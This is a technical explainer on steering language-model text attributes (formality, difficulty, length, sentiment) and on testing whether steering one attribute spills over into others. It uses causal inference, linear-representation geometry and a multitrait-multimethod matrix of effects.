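# Testing whether steering one attribute of generated text leaves the others unchanged

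## Steering a text generator, and what it means to change one attribute only

Steering a text generator means deliberately intervening on it to change an attribute of the text it produces. An attribute is any property of a text that someone can score, such as its formality, length, reading difficulty or sentiment, or whether it refuses a request. People steer generators for everyday reasons, such as getting an explanation that a ten-year-old can follow, and for safety reasons, such as making a model refuse to help with an attack. They usually want to change one attribute and leave the others unchanged. Whether an intervention does this is an empirical question. Psychologists worked out much of the logic for answering it in the 1950s, when they needed to check that a test of one trait was not really measuring another. They called this property discriminant validity.

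### How a language model writes

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The program then picks one token, usually by drawing at random from those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text x, made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, is therefore a product:

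p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model turns incoming tokens into logits through a few dozen layers of computation. At each layer it holds one vector for each token, called an activation, which is typically thousands of numbers long. Each layer adds to the activations and passes them to the next. A mechanism called attention lets the activation at one token draw on those of earlier tokens, so an instruction at the top of a page can affect a word at the bottom.

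### Four places to intervene

One can steer a text generator by changing the input text, the activations, the step that turns logits into a token, or the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model computes.

Changing the input takes the least work. Today it mostly means writing a prompt such as "make this harder to read". Earlier models followed instructions poorly, so researchers trained them to respond to specific controls. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on text that began with a control code, usually naming the kind of source the text came from. Given the code "Horror" and the opening words "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider. Given "Reviews" and the same words, it wrote a 4.0-rated review from a satisfied customer who mentions that their husband cuts his own meat. The codes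 came from structure that the training text already had, such as the website of origin, so each code carried everything typical of its source, which for "Reviews" included topic, tone and layout.

Changing a model's activations gives finer control. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, left GPT-2's weights unchanged and attached a small classifier that estimates how likely a text is to have a chosen attribute. At each token, their method calculates which change to the stored activations would raise that estimate, makes the change, and recomputes the next-token probabilities. Given the prompt "The potato", the unsteered model went on to mention garlic mash, while the model steered towards negative sentiment produced a warning that potatoes can kill you. A strength setting controls the size of the change, and setting it to zero restores the original model.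 Following the classifier alone soon ruins the text, so the method also pushes the text back towards what the unsteered model would have given high probability.

Many current methods add a fixed vector instead. In the version that Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, used, one runs the model on many questions, each followed once by an answer that shows the behaviour and once by an answer that shows its opposite. The steering vector v is the mean activation for the first set minus the mean for the second, at one layer. While the model generates, the program replaces the activation h at that layer with

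h + αv

for every new token. The multiplier α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

Interventions at the decoding step alter the logits and leave the activations unchanged. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, controlled reading level this way. They first counted which tokens are unusually common in news articles written for elementary, intermediate or advanced learners of English. Then, at each step, they took the model's 100 most probable next tokens, picked the half most typical of the level they wanted, and added 1.5 to the logits of that half, which multiplies the odds of each favoured token against an unfavoured one by about 4.5. A language model used as a judge identified the intended level in 84.5% of the resulting texts, compared with 37.1% when the researchers only prompted the generating model. This comparison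 somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the generating model had not been trained to follow instructions. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) describes another decoding method, a numerical setting that controls how strongly a model follows its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request.

Steering a model by changing its weights requires further training. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that increased as the scores of its rewritten text got closer to the requested scores. The trained model needs nothing extra at generation time, but the change remains in place for every later request.

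These methods can produce the same attribute while affecting the model's activations differently. A prompt enters the context once and influences later tokens through attention, whereas a steering vector is typically added with the same strength at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared the two in *Steer Like the LLM* and found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

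As of late 2026, plain prompting is hard to beat. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two small open models, and no activation method produced more of the target concept than a well-made prompt without also doing more damage elsewhere. Prompting also did better overall in the benchmark from *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), although activation methods sometimes matched or beat it when the target was broad. Activation methods are convenient for studying side effects because one can increase the steering strength α gradually and watch what else changes.

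### Efficacy, specificity and spillover

The target attribute is the one an intervention aims to change, and the off-target attributes are all those it should leave unchanged. Efficacy is how far steering changes the target, and specificity is how far it leaves the off-target attributes unchanged. Spillover is a change that steering causes in an off-target attribute. Papers also call it a side effect, interference or behavioural entanglement.

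Neither efficacy nor specificity is enough to judge an intervention by. An intervention that does nothing has perfect specificity, and this happens in practice. Before fine-tuning, the model that Chang and colleagues studied answered 135 of 1,024 rewriting requests by copying the source text. An intervention with high efficacy can also have a great deal of spillover. Adarsh and colleagues steered three models towards or away from behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, and had a language model score the outputs on 15 features of discourse, including formality, ambiguity and depth of reasoning. Of 495 tests, one for each combination of model, behaviour and feature, 424 (86%) showed a statistically significant shift. With hundreds of texts per test, even a small shift will be significant if it is consistent, so this count doesn't show how large the shifts were.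 Still, there is no obvious reason why changing a model's preference for immediate rewards should change its formality.

Specificity also depends on which off-target attributes researchers measure. An and colleagues found that steering towards one reading level did not bring in the vocabulary of the other levels. But those levels are values of the same attribute, and the check would miss a doubling in text length. Yang and colleagues tested for a much wider range of effects, including damage to fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety, but their tests would still miss a shift in formality.

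### From validating a test to validating an intervention

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set two requirements for a psychological test. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits do not correlate too highly. Researchers at the time paid much more attention to convergent validity, but Campbell and Fiske insisted that a test can also fail for lack of discriminant validity.

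Campbell and Fiske's classic case is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, whose validity the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, covering memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Yet the humour part correlated at 0.48 with an ordinary comprehension test, and the mental-states part at 0.47 with a vocabulary test. This made it hard to distinguish what the test measured from general verbal ability. To catch such cases, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods each and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, keep this logic but object that the original guidelines relied on raw correlations, which mix real relationships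 with measurement error, and included no formal significance tests.

The idea applies most directly to language models when we treat the model as a test-taker. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a consumer questionnaire to four older models and checked, among other things, whether their answers about how useful product recommendations are were distinct from their answers about how easy the recommendations are to use. The study measured these answers but did not try to change usefulness while leaving ease of use alone.

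For an intervention, the evidence has to be an effect, which is the counterpart of a correlation between two sets of scores. An example is the change in the formality score when steering targets difficulty. Convergent validity then means that different ways of steering towards difficulty all raise it, and that different measures of difficulty all show the increase. Discriminant validity means that steering towards difficulty does not also steer the text towards formality.

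Interventions differ from correlations in two ways. First, a correlation is symmetric, while an effect may run in only one direction. Making a text harder might make it more formal even if making it more formal doesn't make it harder, so each attribute has to be tested as the target. Second, a high correlation between two attributes would count against a pair of tests meant to measure them separately, but it doesn't show that an intervention on one must change the other. Even if difficulty and formality were correlated in all existing texts, a good editor could still change one without the other.

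### Observing a formal text and making a text formal

Suppose half the texts in a collection are contracts, each 1,000 words long, and half are phone messages, each 20 words long. Nine in ten contracts are formal, and one in ten messages is. The formal texts then average 902 words and the informal ones 118. Making an informal message formal would still leave it at 20 words, because length in this example depends only on the kind of document. The kind of document is a confounder, a factor that influences two attributes and so makes them correlate.

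Causal inference uses different notation for the two situations. p(x|a) is the distribution of texts x among those that happen to have attribute a. p(x|do(a)) is the distribution that results when someone sets the attribute to a, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. In the example, formal texts average 902 words, but if someone makes every text formal, the average is 510 words, the same as if someone makes every text informal. The two distributions are the same if the attribute was assigned at random, which is why experimenters randomise.

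Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, argue that work on controlled generation had mostly targeted p(x|a) when it should have targeted p(x|do(a)). In their example, a model that has learned p(x|a) tends to produce a nurse or a yoga teacher when asked for a woman's biography, and an architect or an attorney when asked for a man's. The two systems from 2019 also target p(x|a). Keskar and colleagues trained their model on this kind of conditional distribution, and Dathathri and colleagues built theirs from the identity that p(x|a) is proportional to p(x) · p(a|x). A generator that reproduced p(x|a) perfectly would make formal texts long because formal texts are long, which is spillover if the goal is to change only formality.

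An experimenter can control a text's formality only indirectly, by setting a prompt, a bias on the logits, a vector or a set of weights. The output's other attributes also depend on that setting. Randomising the prompt lets an experimenter measure the prompt's effects, but it doesn't guarantee that the prompt affects only formality.

### A text that should become harder to read and nothing else

The running example is a request to make a text harder to read without making it more formal or longer. It comes from the rewriting experiments of Chang and colleagues. They measured difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. They measured formality with an index based on the mix of parts of speech, and length by word count.

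On these scores the request is certainly possible to satisfy. Take "The cat got out. Nobody saw it go. We looked all night." Replace the first two full stops with commas, and the average sentence grows from four words to twelve, which raises the Flesch-Kincaid grade by about three school years. The words are the same, so formality and length do not move at all. (Few readers would find the new version three years harder, so the trick also says something about the formula.)

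Language models tend to change other attributes along with the one requested. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make texts harder to read, without mentioning formality, the texts also became more formal. In the smaller model where they tested it, an added instruction to change nothing else did not eliminate the problem. They also point out that requests for text that is "more formal and longer" are common, while requests for "more formal but shorter" text are rare. A benchmark built from everyday requests will therefore tend to miss spillover, because a user who wants both changes will welcome the one they didn't request.

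Testing such an intervention requires checking whether the other attributes changed and deciding what to compare them with. The second step is easy to overlook, but the result of the first depends on it. For example, the harder version of a text might be more formal than the source. The model may make everything it rewrites a little more formal, in which case the right comparison is with its own output when nobody asks for a change in difficulty. Human-written texts at that level of difficulty may also be just as formal, in which case the result looks natural even though formality has changed. The ideal comparison would be with the counterfactual text, the version that would have existed if difficulty had been different and everything else the same, but for most texts nobody has written it.

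## Why a change in one attribute spreads to others

Chang and colleagues asked a model for harder text and got text that was also more formal. At least five mechanisms could cause this. Difficulty and formality may go together in the training data, or their directions inside the model may overlap. The examples used to compute a steering vector may differ in both attributes, or the intervention may act on both at once. Finally, one attribute may partly consist of the other. Each mechanism needs a different test and usually a different fix.

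### Correlations in the training data

A model that learns to imitate text also learns which attributes occur together in it. Hu and Li describe this with a structural causal model, which specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. Theirs has four variables. The text x is the outcome, and the attribute a, such as the sentiment of a review, is the treatment. The confounder z stands for everything else that influences both, such as how popular a restaurant is and what the customer likes. Nobody can measure all of this, so z is latent, meaning that one has to infer it. The proxy c is something measurable that depends on z, such as whether the review is about a restaurant. Together they have the distribution

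p(x, a, z, c) = p(x | a, z) · p(a | z) · p(c | z) · p(z)

The difference between observing an attribute and setting it then lies in how one averages over z:

p(x | a) = Σ p(x | a, z) · p(z | a)

p(x | do(a)) = Σ p(x | a, z) · p(z)

In the earlier example of contracts and phone messages, z is the kind of document. For formal texts, the first formula gives contracts a weight of 0.9, and the second gives them 0.5, which is their share of the whole collection. The two average lengths differ only because these weights differ.

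To generate text from the second formula, Hu and Li's system draws z independently of a, then generates a text from both. Learning a useful z is hard when only a few texts have category labels. They trained one network to infer z from a review and another, the generator, to reconstruct the review from z and a. This isn't enough, because the inferred z can also encode the review's sentiment, and the generator can then reconstruct the review without using a.

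Hu and Li therefore added three objectives. For each review, the system keeps z, switches the sentiment and writes a new version. The first objective rewards new versions in which a classifier detects the new sentiment. The other two aim to keep the confounder unchanged. The z inferred from the new version should match the original z, and it should predict the category label wherever one exists.

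They tested this on Yelp reviews, selected so that 90% of restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of all other reviews were negative. Of the 510,000 training reviews, 10,000 had a category label, and about 1,000 of those broke the pattern. An ordinary model that conditions on sentiment produced the requested sentiment 79.1% of the time, and its texts followed the pattern 78.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no correlation. The causal model produced the requested sentiment 96.3% of the time, and its texts followed the pattern 59.8% of the time.

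A version with the sentiment objective but without the two objectives that hold the confounder fixed produced the requested sentiment 91.1% of the time, but followed the pattern 89.2% of the time. Compared with the ordinary model, efficacy improved but spillover got worse. This is probably because the classifier had also learned from the biased reviews, so it rated text as more positive when it was about a restaurant.

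The causal model also had drawbacks. On biographies in which gender and occupation were correlated, it reduced the bias score from 84.7% to 62.4%, but perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from 17 to 32. Its rewrites of Yelp reviews had the requested sentiment 77.0% of the time, but their word overlap with the originals was only 42.3 out of 100. Two earlier methods scored about 80 on overlap, largely because they often left the text unchanged.

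Correlations of this kind can also weaken control over the target attribute. In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write news headlines from an article and a control code, "short" or "long". Headline length was partly predictable from the article alone. Articles that mentioned Petfinder tended to have short headlines, for example, and those that mentioned USA Today tended to have long ones. A classifier given only the article predicted the length correctly 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always choosing the more common length. The headline model produced the requested length in 89.6% of cases when the code matched the length of the original headline, but in only 64.1% when it didn't.

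To break the correlation, they had the model write a headline of the other length for each article, kept the correct ones, and retrained the model on the enlarged set. On a test set with equally many long and short headlines, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 82.5%. A test that uses only the natural pairings of request and context will therefore overstate how well steering works.

### Overlapping directions

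According to the linear representation hypothesis, an attribute corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so moving activations along that direction gives more of the attribute. Much work on steering relies on this hypothesis, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) documents that a substantial fraction of papers use it as a working assumption to justify their methods.

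Suppose that difficulty has the direction u and formality the direction w, both of length 1, and that the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3. The formality reading of an activation h is the dot product h · w. A push of 5 along the difficulty direction gives

(h + 5u) · w = h · w + 5 × 0.3 = h · w + 1.5

The formality reading rises by 1.5 for any text. It would fall by 1.5 if the cosine were −0.3, and it would not change if the directions were perpendicular.

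If a model represents more attributes than its activations have numbers, some of the attributes' directions must overlap, because a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Storing more features than dimensions, in slightly overlapping directions, is called superposition. The overlap can be very small. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online essay, explains that the cosine between two random directions is typically around 1/√d, and that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the typical cosine is 1/64, and a push of 5 would move an unrelated reading by about 0.08. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore more likely to come from correlated training data or badly chosen examples than from a shortage of dimensions alone.

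Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out when steering one attribute can leave others unchanged. They consider only the last step of the computation, where the model gives word y after context x a probability proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), with λ(x) a vector for the context and γ(y) a vector for the word. A concept is something that can vary in isolation, such as the change from male to female that turns "king" into "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because they cannot vary independently.

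Each concept then has two directions. Differences between words, such as γ("queen") − γ("king") for gender, share the concept's word direction. Differences between contexts share its context direction if they change the probability of that concept but not of any concept separable from it. Park and colleagues prove that the context direction of one concept is perpendicular to the word direction of any separable concept. The log-odds of "roi" against "king" equal λ(x) · (γ("roi") − γ("king")), so a push along the context direction for gender doesn't change them. Steering this way would then leave separable concepts unchanged at any strength.

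This guarantee covers only directions that meet the definition, which already requires separable concepts to stay the same. A direction computed as the difference between two mean activations may not meet that definition. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also treats causal separability as an assumption, which makes steering without side effects an ideal case.

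Park and colleagues also show that training doesn't determine the angles between word vectors. If one multiplies every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse of its transpose, all the probabilities stay the same but the angles change. (*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can still leave independent concepts almost perpendicular, which would explain why ordinary cosines are sometimes informative.) They therefore define a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that makes separable concepts perpendicular, and propose the formula

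⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The derivation assumes that a causal inner product exists and that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the space. It also assumes that, for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the readings for two separable concepts are independent. Even then the formula is one of a family, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among its members.

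The tests covered 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, mostly verb forms and other word-level changes. All but one had a consistent direction, and most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product. With the prompt "Long live the", adding the male-to-female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the likelihood of "King" relative to "king". These tests used single-token words and the final layer, so they provide little evidence about a formality vector added halfway through the model. Many attributes also lack suitable word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example.

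The nearly perpendicular directions are also weak evidence about what the model learned. The essay on feature geometry reports rerunning the code from a follow-up paper by Park and colleagues and finding the same pattern for joy and sadness, for random lists of words, and for untrained word vectors. In a space this large, correcting for the covariance makes almost everything nearly perpendicular, even joy and sadness, which should point in opposite directions.

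Cosines also predict spillover poorly in practice. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards dozens of behaviours and scored 67 behaviours each time. The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in spillover, and the best alternative measure of similarity 23%. Among pairs of behaviours that each affected the other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

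The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot explain why steering thoroughness changes uncertainty by a different amount than steering uncertainty changes thoroughness. The overlap calculation above can explain it if the direction used to steer an attribute differs from the direction used to measure it, because the two spillovers then depend on different dot products. Later layers also transform the steering change before it affects a word.

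### Examples that differ in more than the target

A steering vector is usually the difference between the mean activations of two sets of examples, so it includes whatever distinguishes the sets on average. If a vector for difficulty is computed from difficult examples that are also longer than the easy ones, it points partly towards length, even if the model represents difficulty and length by perpendicular directions. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task as common unintended differences.

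Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a case where the unintended difference dominated. They asked a small Llama model whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered that it follows, so it was almost perfect on questions such as whether "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob". It got every contradiction wrong, including "Alice is married to Alice" after "Alice is married to Bob".

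They then built a vector from the model's successes minus its failures. When they applied it only to the kinds of question the model had failed, accuracy on those rose to 100% and the others were unaffected. This did not show that the model's reasoning had been repaired, because success and failure in these data were almost perfectly tied to the answer labels, so the vector mostly encoded a label. When they applied it to questions the model already answered correctly, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model labeled valid inferences as contradictions. On other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the label's logit had much the same effect as the vector.

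The clean result comes from one model with a billion parameters. A larger Qwen model started at only 45.2% on the questions meant to show preserved competence, too low for the test to apply. The case is still useful for choosing off-target measures, because it shows that a test must include tasks that an unintended difference could affect. Trivia questions would have missed the problem, because their answers don't use the labels.

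### Interventions that act on several variables

An intervention can also have several effects of its own, even when the target attribute is well defined and the examples are well matched. Woodward (2023), a philosopher of science, sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* what an ideal intervention would look like. An intervention I on a variable X, made to find out whether X causes Y, should meet four conditions:

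- I is the only cause of X, and so overrides whatever else would have determined it.
- I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that affects Y by a route that bypasses X also causes I.
- I leaves unchanged every cause of Y that does not lie on the path from I through X to Y.

Woodward illustrates the second condition with the placebo effect. Giving patients a drug may help them recover because they expect it to, even if the drug itself does nothing. Taking the drug is then correlated with recovery, even when the experimenter freely chooses whom to treat, but the drug does not cause the recovery.

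Suppose I is a prompt, X is the difficulty of the text and Y is its formality. The prompt "rewrite this for doctoral students" fails the first condition because the source text still influences how difficult the result is. It fails the second because it names an audience, and a writer might adopt a more formal tone for that audience at any level of difficulty. It would fail the third if a researcher used it mainly on legal documents, and the fourth if the model also changed the topic or genre.

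Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it changes several variables at once, and soft when it influences its target without overriding the target's other causes. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that interventions in psychology are likely to be both, and that researchers lack the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from them. For example, a conversation meant to change one of a person's beliefs may also change their mood. Steering is somewhat easier to study, because an experimenter can run the same model on the same input with and without the intervention. But that comparison can't show whether a prompt changed formality directly or by changing the text's difficulty.

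Steering vectors can also be fat-handed, since they typically act even on tokens where the attribute is not at issue. To test whether any push of that size would disturb the text, Ong and colleagues steered with random directions. These changed the scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the median significant spillover from real steering vectors was 0.20 to 0.25. Most of the spillover therefore depended on the direction of the push at the strengths they used, which they had chosen to avoid degenerate text.

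### Attributes that depend on each other by definition

Some spillover is unavoidable because of what the attributes mean. A text's word count equals its number of sentences times its average sentence length. A text of 120 words in ten sentences averages 12 words per sentence. To raise the average to 20, a writer can merge the text into six sentences or lengthen it to 200 words, but cannot keep both the sentence count and the word count. Woodward's fourth condition fails here for logical reasons, so better steering would not help.

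Nested categories cause the same problem. A text about a mammal is also a text about an animal, so steering towards mammals must also steer towards animals. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues extend their theory to such hierarchies and test it on more than 900 concepts. If the directions for a category and its parent category were perpendicular, that would suggest an error.

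An attribute's definition can also make a request to change it ambiguous. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* uses the example of total cholesterol, which includes HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. The effect of raising the total depends on which one rises. Similarly, one can raise a text's Flesch-Kincaid grade with longer sentences or with longer words. Joining sentences with commas doesn't change the formality index, while replacing short verbs with long nouns would probably raise it. The same increase in grade can therefore have very different effects on formality.

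### Telling the causes apart

The tests range in effort from having someone try to write a text with the requested combination of attributes, which needs no model, to one that requires training a new model.

| Possible cause | What to do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence by definition | Try to write the text, or work out from the formulas whether it can exist | No such text is possible |
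| Fat-handed intervention | Change the target by the same amount in other ways | The spillover differs between methods |
| Flawed examples | Rebuild the vector from pairs that match on the off-target attribute | The spillover shrinks |
| Overlapping directions | Vary the strength, and take the dot product of the push with the direction that reads the off-target attribute | The spillover survives matched pairs and follows strength times dot product |
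| Correlated training data | Retrain on data in which the attributes are independent | The spillover shrinks for all methods |

More than one of these results can hold at once. If a model represents difficulty and formality by overlapping directions because the two go together in its training data, retraining should reduce the overlap as well. Using a classifier like the one Chai and colleagues trained on articles alone takes little compute and can show whether a correlation exists in the data, but not whether the correlation causes the spillover. A difference between two methods doesn't prove that either is fat-handed if one reached a Flesch-Kincaid grade with longer sentences and the other reached the same grade with longer words.

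Two of these explanations can be ruled out for the harder texts that came out more formal. The three sentences about the cat became harder without becoming more formal or longer, so greater difficulty doesn't by definition bring greater formality. Chang and colleagues used a prompt rather than a steering vector, so flawed examples used to build a vector can't be the cause. The remaining explanations are correlated training data, overlapping directions, and a prompt that conveys more than difficulty. Rewording the prompt in several ways, while holding fixed the grade and the mix of sentence length and word length, would test the last explanation. If every wording raised formality by the same amount, the source would more likely be the model or its training data.

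## The basic test: steer each attribute and measure all of them

Researchers have to measure spillover before they can trace its cause. The basic test is to take a list of attributes, steer each one in turn, and score every output on all of them.

### Filling the matrix

The test has five steps:

1. List the attributes and decide how to score each one. Include close relatives of each target.
2. Choose a set of prompts and generate an unsteered output for each.
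3. Steer one attribute at a time on the same prompts, at several strengths and in both directions, with every other setting fixed.
4. Score every output on every attribute, including outputs that come out broken or empty.
5. For each prompt, subtract the unsteered score from the steered score, and average the differences over prompts.

The averages form a matrix with one row per intervention and one column per attribute. The diagonal cells show efficacy, such as the effect of steering formality on formality, and all other cells show spillover. Each steering strength has its own matrix.

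Attributes closely related to the target matter because they are the most likely to change with it. For formality, these might be politeness, reading difficulty and length. Showing that steering formality doesn't make texts more likely to be about football would be little evidence that it leaves other attributes unchanged.

Even a careful list of attributes to measure will miss something. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) prompted models to write social media posts with chosen levels of five personality traits. When they set openness to experience extremely low, the posts they looked at expressed conservative political views. Political leaning was not one of the five traits, so the trait scores would not have shown this.

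Keeping the other settings fixed is difficult. When An and colleagues steered reading level through the logits, they capped elementary texts at 650 tokens, intermediate ones at 800 and advanced ones at 1,000, to match the articles in their corpus. The caps were reasonable for their purpose, but if someone also measured the effect of steering on length, part of any effect could come from the caps.

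Broken outputs have to stay in the data because steering affects which outputs break. If 20 of 100 outputs turn into gibberish and a researcher drops them, the remaining 80 come from the prompts on which steering did the least harm.

### Standardised effects and the spillover ratio

Reading difficulty may be in school grades and length in words, so the raw differences are not comparable. The usual solution is to divide each one by the standard deviation of that attribute among the unsteered outputs:

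eᵢⱼ = (mean of attribute j when steering i − mean of attribute j without steering) / sⱼ

Every row should use the same sⱼ. Steered outputs are a poor basis for estimating it, because steering can make texts more alike and so shrink the standard deviation. The choice of prompts also affects sⱼ. If the prompts range from phone messages to contracts, sⱼ is large and every effect looks small. Standardised effects from two studies are therefore comparable only if their prompts are about equally varied.

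The spillover ratio then relates each off-target effect to the effect on the target:

rᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ / eᵢᵢ

Here is an invented example with three attributes, in standard deviations:

| Steered attribute | Change in formality | Change in reading difficulty | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Reading difficulty | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Length | 0.0 | −0.3 | 1.5 |

Steering formality has a spillover ratio of 0.7 / 1.2 = 0.58 for difficulty and 0.1 / 1.2 = 0.08 for length. Each standard deviation of added formality therefore comes with 0.58 standard deviations of added difficulty. Steering difficulty has a ratio of only 0.30 for formality, so spillover between the two is less of a problem for someone who wants harder texts than for someone who wants more formal ones. Steering texts to be longer makes them slightly easier, with a ratio of −0.20 for difficulty.

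The ratio is misleading when steering barely works. An intervention that moves its target by 0.05 and another attribute by 0.04 has a ratio of 0.8, but both effects may be noise. It is therefore best to report the effects alongside the ratios.

### Comparing methods at equal efficacy

Spillover usually grows with steering strength, so a weak intervention looks more specific than a strong one. Suppose one method for steering formality moves it by 1.2 and difficulty by 0.7, while another moves them by 0.4 and 0.3. The second has less spillover but a worse ratio of spillover to target effect, 0.75 against 0.58. Comparing ratios isn't enough either, because the ratio can change with strength. The fairest comparison is to run each method at many strengths, plot the off-target effect against the target effect, and compare spillover where both methods move the target by the same amount.

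Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, made this kind of comparison for text quality. They studied diffusion language models, which start from corrupted text and refine all positions together over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They steered sentiment, topic and style through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a small number of more interpretable features. One version steered equally at every step, and an adaptive version concentrated on the steps where the attribute normally takes shape. They ran both at 20 strengths and compared quality where both had the same target score, interpolating where necessary. The adaptive version produced better text in 82.2% of these comparisons.

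Their measure of spillover, which they call cross-attribute interference, is the average absolute change in the off-target attributes:

interference = (1/m) Σ |steered score − unsteered score|

where the sum runs over the m attributes that nobody tried to steer, and the scores are a classifier's confidence in percent. This puts a whole row of the matrix into one number, at the cost of hiding which attribute changed and in which direction. On a small model called MDLM, interference reached 57 percentage points with uniform steering and 33 with adaptive steering. On the other models the gap narrowed or reversed.

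Zhou and colleagues compared interference at each method's best setting, so the methods did not always steer the target attribute equally well. When they steered one attribute at a time on MDLM, the average target scores were nearly equal, at 89.5% for uniform steering and 89.1% for adaptive steering. On LLaDA, a larger model, the averages were 95.0% for uniform and 84.8% for adaptive, so a lower interference score for adaptive steering there could partly reflect weaker steering.

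A side experiment in the same paper is more informative about individual attributes. Zhou and colleagues steered sentiment towards positive with different numbers of features and scored the results for sentiment, topic and formality. With 20 features, the changes in percentage points were:

| Model | Positive sentiment | Sports topic | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | +58.5 | +6.4 | +2.2 |
| SEDD | +42.5 | −0.3 | +32.3 |
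| DREAM | +24.8 | −6.5 | +19.0 |
| LLaDA | +10.9 | −10.4 | +4.2 |

The paper describes the interference at this setting as modest, which is fair for MDLM but not for SEDD or DREAM, where formality rose about three quarters as much as sentiment. In LLaDA, the sports score fell almost as much as sentiment rose.

Steering 50 features in SEDD raised sentiment by 59.5 points, about as much as steering 20 did in MDLM. Formality also rose, by 36.8 points in SEDD and 2.2 in MDLM. The two models have the same architecture and training data but different training objectives, so a correlation between positive and formal writing in the data can't explain the difference by itself. The features also came from separate autoencoders, which may contribute to the difference.

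### The link to the multitrait-multimethod matrix

This matrix is Campbell and Fiske's with interventions as rows and effects in place of correlations. The "multimethod" part carries over if one steers and scores each attribute in several ways. With three attributes, two ways of steering and two ways of scoring, the matrix has six rows and six columns. The attribute steered is also the attribute scored in 12 of the 36 cells. Convergent validity requires large effects in all 12, and discriminant validity requires small effects in the other 24. The larger matrix can also help locate a problem. If a formality prompt makes texts harder to read but a formality vector doesn't, the problem is probably in the prompt.

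Serapio-García and colleagues came close to this design. They first checked the measures by giving 18 models two personality questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. Both cover the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. To get varied answers, they repeated the questionnaires under 1,250 combinations of instructions and short biographies. They then compared the correlation between two measures of the same trait with the correlations between measures of different traits, and required the same-trait correlation to be higher by at least 0.40 on average.

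Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest model in its family, met this standard, with an average same-trait correlation of 0.90 and a gap of 0.51. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a same-trait correlation of 0.84, which looks excellent, but a gap of only 0.28. Measures of different traits therefore correlated at about 0.56 on average. Checking only convergent validity would have missed this. (Errors in the scoring instruments can also create or hide spillover.)

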